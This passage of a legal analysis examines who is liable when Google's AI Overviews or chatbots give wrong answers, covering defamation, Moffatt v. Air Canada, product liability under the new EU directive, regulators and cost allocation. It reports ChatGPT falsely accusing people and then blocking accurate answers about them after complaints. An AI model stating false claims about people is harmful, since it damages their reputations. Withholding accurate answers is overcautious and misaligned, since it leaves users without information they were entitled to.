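Even if the company won on the speech question, a defamation case could continue. A newspaper's articles are its own speech, but people can still sue over false ones. The First Amendment affects those cases mainly by setting the level of fault a plaintiff must prove. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove actual malice.

Google therefore already gets much of the benefit in its current cases, where both sides argue under the ordinary rules. It could lose that benefit if a court decided that an Overview is nobody's speech. Starbuck might then argue that he doesn't have to prove actual malice, because the Constitution requires that proof only to protect speech.

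A court might also treat the Overview as a defective product. Conway let product claims against the chatbot's maker proceed, which could lead to strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. It is uncertain whether strict liability would cover damaged reputations, since product law mostly deals with physical injuries.

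### Would liability suppress useful answers?

The main practical argument for protecting Google is that it might otherwise stop answering useful questions. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that opponents of the 2023 bill feared AI products would become too cautious to be usable. Google's incentives make this plausible. If it earned five cents from each Overview about a company's legal troubles, a $150,000 judgment would cancel the earnings from three million of them.

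Complaints could have the same effect. Suppose an Overview correctly says that a roofer was convicted of fraud, and the roofer tells Google that this is false. Checking the claim costs money and removing the Overview costs almost nothing, so Google has little reason to keep it up. American courts interpreted Section 230 broadly in the 1990s partly because they expected services to respond to complaints by removing material without checking it.

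Some evidence suggests that AI companies do. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The block also prevented accurate answers about them, and about other people with the same names.

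In a milder example, Google withdrew some Overviews on liver tests after press criticism. No study appears to have counted how many summaries companies have withheld after complaints, or how many of those were accurate.

The loss would also be smaller in search than in a chatbot, because readers could find a newspaper report about the convicted roofer in the ordinary links, which Section 230 still protects.

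Courts could reduce the incentive to delete accurate summaries by basing liability on whether Google checked its text against the cited report, not merely on whether someone complained. Google could then keep the Overview without much risk if the report names the roofer and describes the conviction. If the report names a different firm, Google could delete the sentence without removing anything readers need.

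## Who pays when a reader acts on a wrong answer?

A reader who acts on a wrong AI Overview will usually bear the loss. Defamation law helps people whom a summary describes falsely, but readers who are misled need a different claim, and courts have rarely made publishers pay for wrong information. Someone who suffers a physical injury has the best prospects in the European Union, where new product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Someone who only loses money has a weak case almost everywhere.

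A wrong answer can injure a reader or cost them money, as two invented examples show. Anna asks Google how many tablets of a painkiller she can safely take in a day. The Overview gives eight, but the limit is four. She takes eight a day and after a week is in hospital with liver damage. Ben asks how much he can give his daughter this year without paying tax. The Overview gives €30,000, but the limit is €20,000. He gives her €30,000 and later gets a €2,000 tax bill.

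### Air Canada's chatbot

The closest precedent for a negligence claim is a Canadian case involving Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and later applied, but Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the journey.

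In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, although the fares and taxes listed in his decision add up to C$670.88.

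Moffatt had to prove five things. Anna and Ben would have more trouble with several of them.

| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to take care | Air Canada was selling to a customer | Doubtful, because Google sold them nothing |
| A false statement | The policy did not allow late applications | The dose and the tax limit were wrong |
| Carelessness | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate | Google could have compared the answer with the cited pages |
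| Reasonable reliance | A customer had no reason to distrust the chatbot | Google would point to its warning and its links |
| Loss caused by relying on it | The difference in fares | Liver damage and a €2,000 tax bill |

The biggest obstacle to a claim is showing that Google owed the reader a duty of care. Air Canada wrote the refund policy itself and could easily have checked the chatbot's answer against it. Google doesn't make Anna's painkiller or set Ben's tax limit, and neither Anna nor Ben paid for the answer. A judge may also hesitate to find a duty because a single wrong answer can reach a million people, making the possible damages almost unlimited.

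Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning helps Anna less than it helped Moffatt, because Google's links lead to other people's websites and Google warns that its AI can make mistakes. The decision also comes from a tribunal, not a court, as the legal magazine Business Law Today notes, so it has limited weight elsewhere.

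Google's warning would make it easier to argue that Anna was unreasonable to rely on the answer, even though experiments suggest that such warnings do little to change what readers believe. A judge might also reduce her damages because she didn't read the leaflet in the box. But the warning could hurt Google too, because it shows that the company expected wrong answers. If comparing the answer with the cited pages would have caught the mistake, Anna can argue that Google should have done that and not just warned her.

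### Mushrooms and horseradish

Under product liability law, a person injured by an exploding kettle, for example, has to prove that the kettle was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. However, courts in the US and the EU have refused to apply this rule to printed information.

The leading American case is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not its ideas and expression. It feared that authors would stop sharing knowledge if they had to pay for every mistake, however careful they were.

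The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. The judges suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. An Overview doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is produced by software but consists of prose.

The mushroom hunters' negligence claim also failed, because the court found that publishers have no duty to check their books. Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom book, but had bought finished copies from a British publisher. Google's own system writes the Overview, which makes Google more like an author, and the book's authors were not defendants. The court also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, citing a case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* was liable for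 a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of approval. Anna could compare that seal with Google's claim that top web results back up its Overviews, though Google has never guaranteed any particular answer.

The similar cases listed by the Ninth Circuit would do little to help Ben. Investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications from Standard & Poor's could not recover their losses from the company, and *The Wall Street Journal* was not liable for describing some bonds inaccurately. In the US, Google might also use Section 230 as a defense against either reader if the error came from someone else's page.

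*Unsettled Law* (2024) questions whether the protection for books makes sense for generative AI. A book is written for a broad audience, while an AI system can adapt its answer to one person and may give people what it predicts they want to hear. This argument is stronger for a long chatbot conversation than for an Overview, but even an Overview answers the particular question someone typed.

The EU case concerned a much smaller mistake. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper published a tip about treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish, and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a painful toxic reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and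 the newspaper was merely the medium. The reader could still try a fault-based claim under national law.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the law behind the horseradish ruling. It expressly counts software and AI systems as products, even when people use them over the internet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date by one day, so the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

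Two of Google's best arguments against a negligence claim are much weaker under the directive. It covers products that a business supplies free of charge, so it doesn't matter that Anna paid nothing, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

But the directive's introductory text also states that information, such as media files and e-books, is not a product. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, the AI companies might therefore rely on the horseradish ruling and argue that their models' output is only information. The article gives the counter-argument that a model may be a "related service", like the live traffic data that a navigation device needs to work. The directive treats such services as parts of the product.

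The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a study by law professors from several countries, gives the most detailed answer to this problem. The professors return to the horseradish example and suppose that a reader finds a recipe on a social media platform that gives an application time of eight hours instead of eight minutes.

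| How the wrong recipe reached the reader | Could the platform be liable? |
|---|---|
| A user made a typing error, and the AI system only displayed the post | No, as with a printed newspaper |
| The AI system wrote the recipe from several sources | Yes |
| Many posts gave the right time, but faulty training made the system show only the wrong one | Yes, though on a less certain legal basis |

On this reading, Google could be liable if its system combined several pages into a wrong dose for Anna. A faithful paraphrase of one wrong page is harder to classify, because the system wrote new sentences but did not introduce the error. According to the study, the Court of Justice will have to decide where liability begins.

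An Overview might also count as a service, which the directive mostly excludes. The European Law Institute compares a product to driving one's own car and a service to taking a taxi. It asks who chose the software, who decided when to use it, who typed the input and who is first to check the result. For AI Mode the answer is usually the reader, so AI Mode looks like a product. Anna typed her own question into ordinary search, but Google decided to answer it with AI. That control, which makes Overviews hard for readers to avoid, could help Google in court because it makes an Overview look more like a service.

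Even then, Google might be liable as the maker of software it uses for its own service. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2001, when a hospital had used a defective fluid made by another hospital with the same owner. It is uncertain whether the court would extend that ruling to software so closely tied to the service.

### Proving a defective answer

Anna would still have to prove a defect, and one wrong answer may not be enough. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the European Law Institute points out that some software errors are unavoidable. A court could reasonably decide that people expect a search engine not to give double the safe dose of a common medicine. It is less likely to decide that they expect the right answer about a rare interaction between two drugs.

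The directive's rules on evidence may help Anna more than its definition of a product. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order Google to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the extracts its model received. If Google refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Anna would need a screenshot or Google's records to show what she read, because a later search might produce a different answer.

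She also took the tablets herself. National law decides whether a reader's own decision breaks the link between a defect and an injury, so the result could differ between, say, Austria and France. A court can reduce her compensation if she was careless, for example by ignoring the leaflet.

Google may have another defence in the first few years. The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December, and Google launched Overviews long before that. An update can legally turn old software into a new product, but only if it substantially modifies the software. Under the directive's general test, the update must change the product in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increase or alter the danger. Google could argue that replacing one Gemini model with another is routine and usually makes answers safer.

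The new EU product liability rules do not require proof of fault. Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that people "no longer need to prove negligence" (Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*), though EU product liability has not required it since 1985. The important changes for AI are that the new rules expressly cover software and help claimants with evidence. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) explains that the old rules remain in force in Britain while the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consults on changes.

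### Why Ben gets nothing from the directive

Ben cannot use the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover a purely financial loss such as a tax bill, and companies cannot claim under it. The outdated capital gains tax rates that Which? found in Overviews are therefore a kind of error that the new rules leave to national law.

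A second proposed EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have made such national claims easier by helping people obtain evidence and prove fault. The European Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, had already criticised this proposal and the one that did become law, taken together, as "a half-hearted approach".

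Ben's remaining option at EU level is the Digital Services Act, which lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its duties. He would have to show that Google broke one of those duties and that the breach led to his tax bill, and few people would attempt that for €2,000.

### What regulators can order

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured reader to sue, and they can deal with errors that cost each person too little to justify a lawsuit.

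| Regulator | What it could investigate | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive claims about accuracy | Order a company to stop, and seek penalties if it breaks the order |
| US state attorneys general | Deceptive practices under state law | Ask courts for bans, penalties and often refunds |
| European Commission | How very large search engines assess and reduce serious risks, including to public health | Require changes and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
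| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Breaches of consumer law | Require changes and compensation, and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

A regulator usually needs a specific claim to check before it can act. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text, of advertising it as 98% accurate when a test had found 53%. Google publishes no accuracy figure for Overviews that could be compared with a test result, so a regulator would have to rely on Google's vaguer statements. A rule that punishes only false claims may encourage companies to publish less.

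In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026). The request is an early step, and it is not clear that it concerns wrong answers.

The Digital Services Act seems better suited to the problem because the Commission doesn't need to find a false advertisement. The Commission could ask how Google measures errors in health Overviews and what it does about them. However, neither a fine nor a change to the product would compensate Anna. Consumer groups in the EU can bring joint claims for many people, but they would have to address the possibility that Google's system gave each person a different answer.

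### Dividing the cost of mistakes

Scholars of accident law often ask who could have prevented an accident most cheaply, a test associated with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Suppose Google shows a million Overviews about medicine doses, and the wrong ones cause €50,000 of harm. Suppose also that comparing each answer with its cited pages costs half a cent, or €5,000 in total, and prevents €40,000 of that harm.

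If every reader spent one minute checking instead, that would take about 16,700 hours, worth €250,000 at €15 an hour, compared with €5,000 for Google. But readers who are only curious don't need to check. If one reader in 50 is about to take the medicine, and only those readers check, their cost falls to €5,000 too. The case for having Google check is still stronger, because few readers do. When the cited page is itself wrong, Google's comparison would not reveal the error, and the page's author could correct it most cheaply.

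The table compares three rules using these figures. It assumes that complaints would prevent a fifth of the harm, and that under the other rules every reader with a valid claim sues and wins.

| Rule | What Google does | Google pays | Readers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to correct after notice | Waits for complaints | The cost of handling them | €40,000 |
| Negligence | Checks every answer | €5,000 | €10,000 |
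| Liability without fault | Checks every answer | €15,000 | Nothing |

A duty to correct errors once notified works better for defamation than for bad advice. The doctor in Aachen knew at once that the accusation against him was false, and he complained the same day. Anna has no reason to complain until she gets ill, and Ben may not discover his mistake until the tax office writes to him. Expert groups can report errors earlier, but Google may remove the Overviews for only some wordings of a question, as it did with liver tests.

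Under a negligence rule, Google would have to check the answers, because €5,000 of checking prevents €40,000 of harm. After that it would have little reason to reduce the remaining €10,000 of harm. Courts would also have to decide what a careful search company does, which is difficult when only the company knows how its system works. Under liability without fault, courts would not have to decide this. Google would have to pay for the remaining harm, so it would benefit from any further improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents.

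Liability without fault could also make Google withdraw useful answers. Suppose it earns 1.2 cents from each of these Overviews, or €12,000 in total. It would profit by €7,000 under the negligence rule but lose €3,000 under liability without fault, so it would probably stop showing them. If each Overview saves a reader time worth five cents, readers would lose €50,000 of benefit to avoid €10,000 of harm. The court in the mushroom case raised a similar concern about books.

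Manic (2026), commenting on the Munich ruling in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts this kind of caution and expects answer engines to stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. Similar caution might be welcome for questions about medicine doses, but it would be a greater loss for questions such as Ben's, where the official guidance may be long and hard to understand.

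If courts accept the European Law Institute's reading of the EU's rules, Google would have to pay for physical injuries caused by a defective answer without proof of fault, while people with financial losses would still have to prove negligence. This division seems reasonable because injuries are more serious and a company can avoid many of them by withholding a few risky kinds of answer. Making Google pay for every financial loss could affect answers about almost anything people buy, sell or pay tax on.
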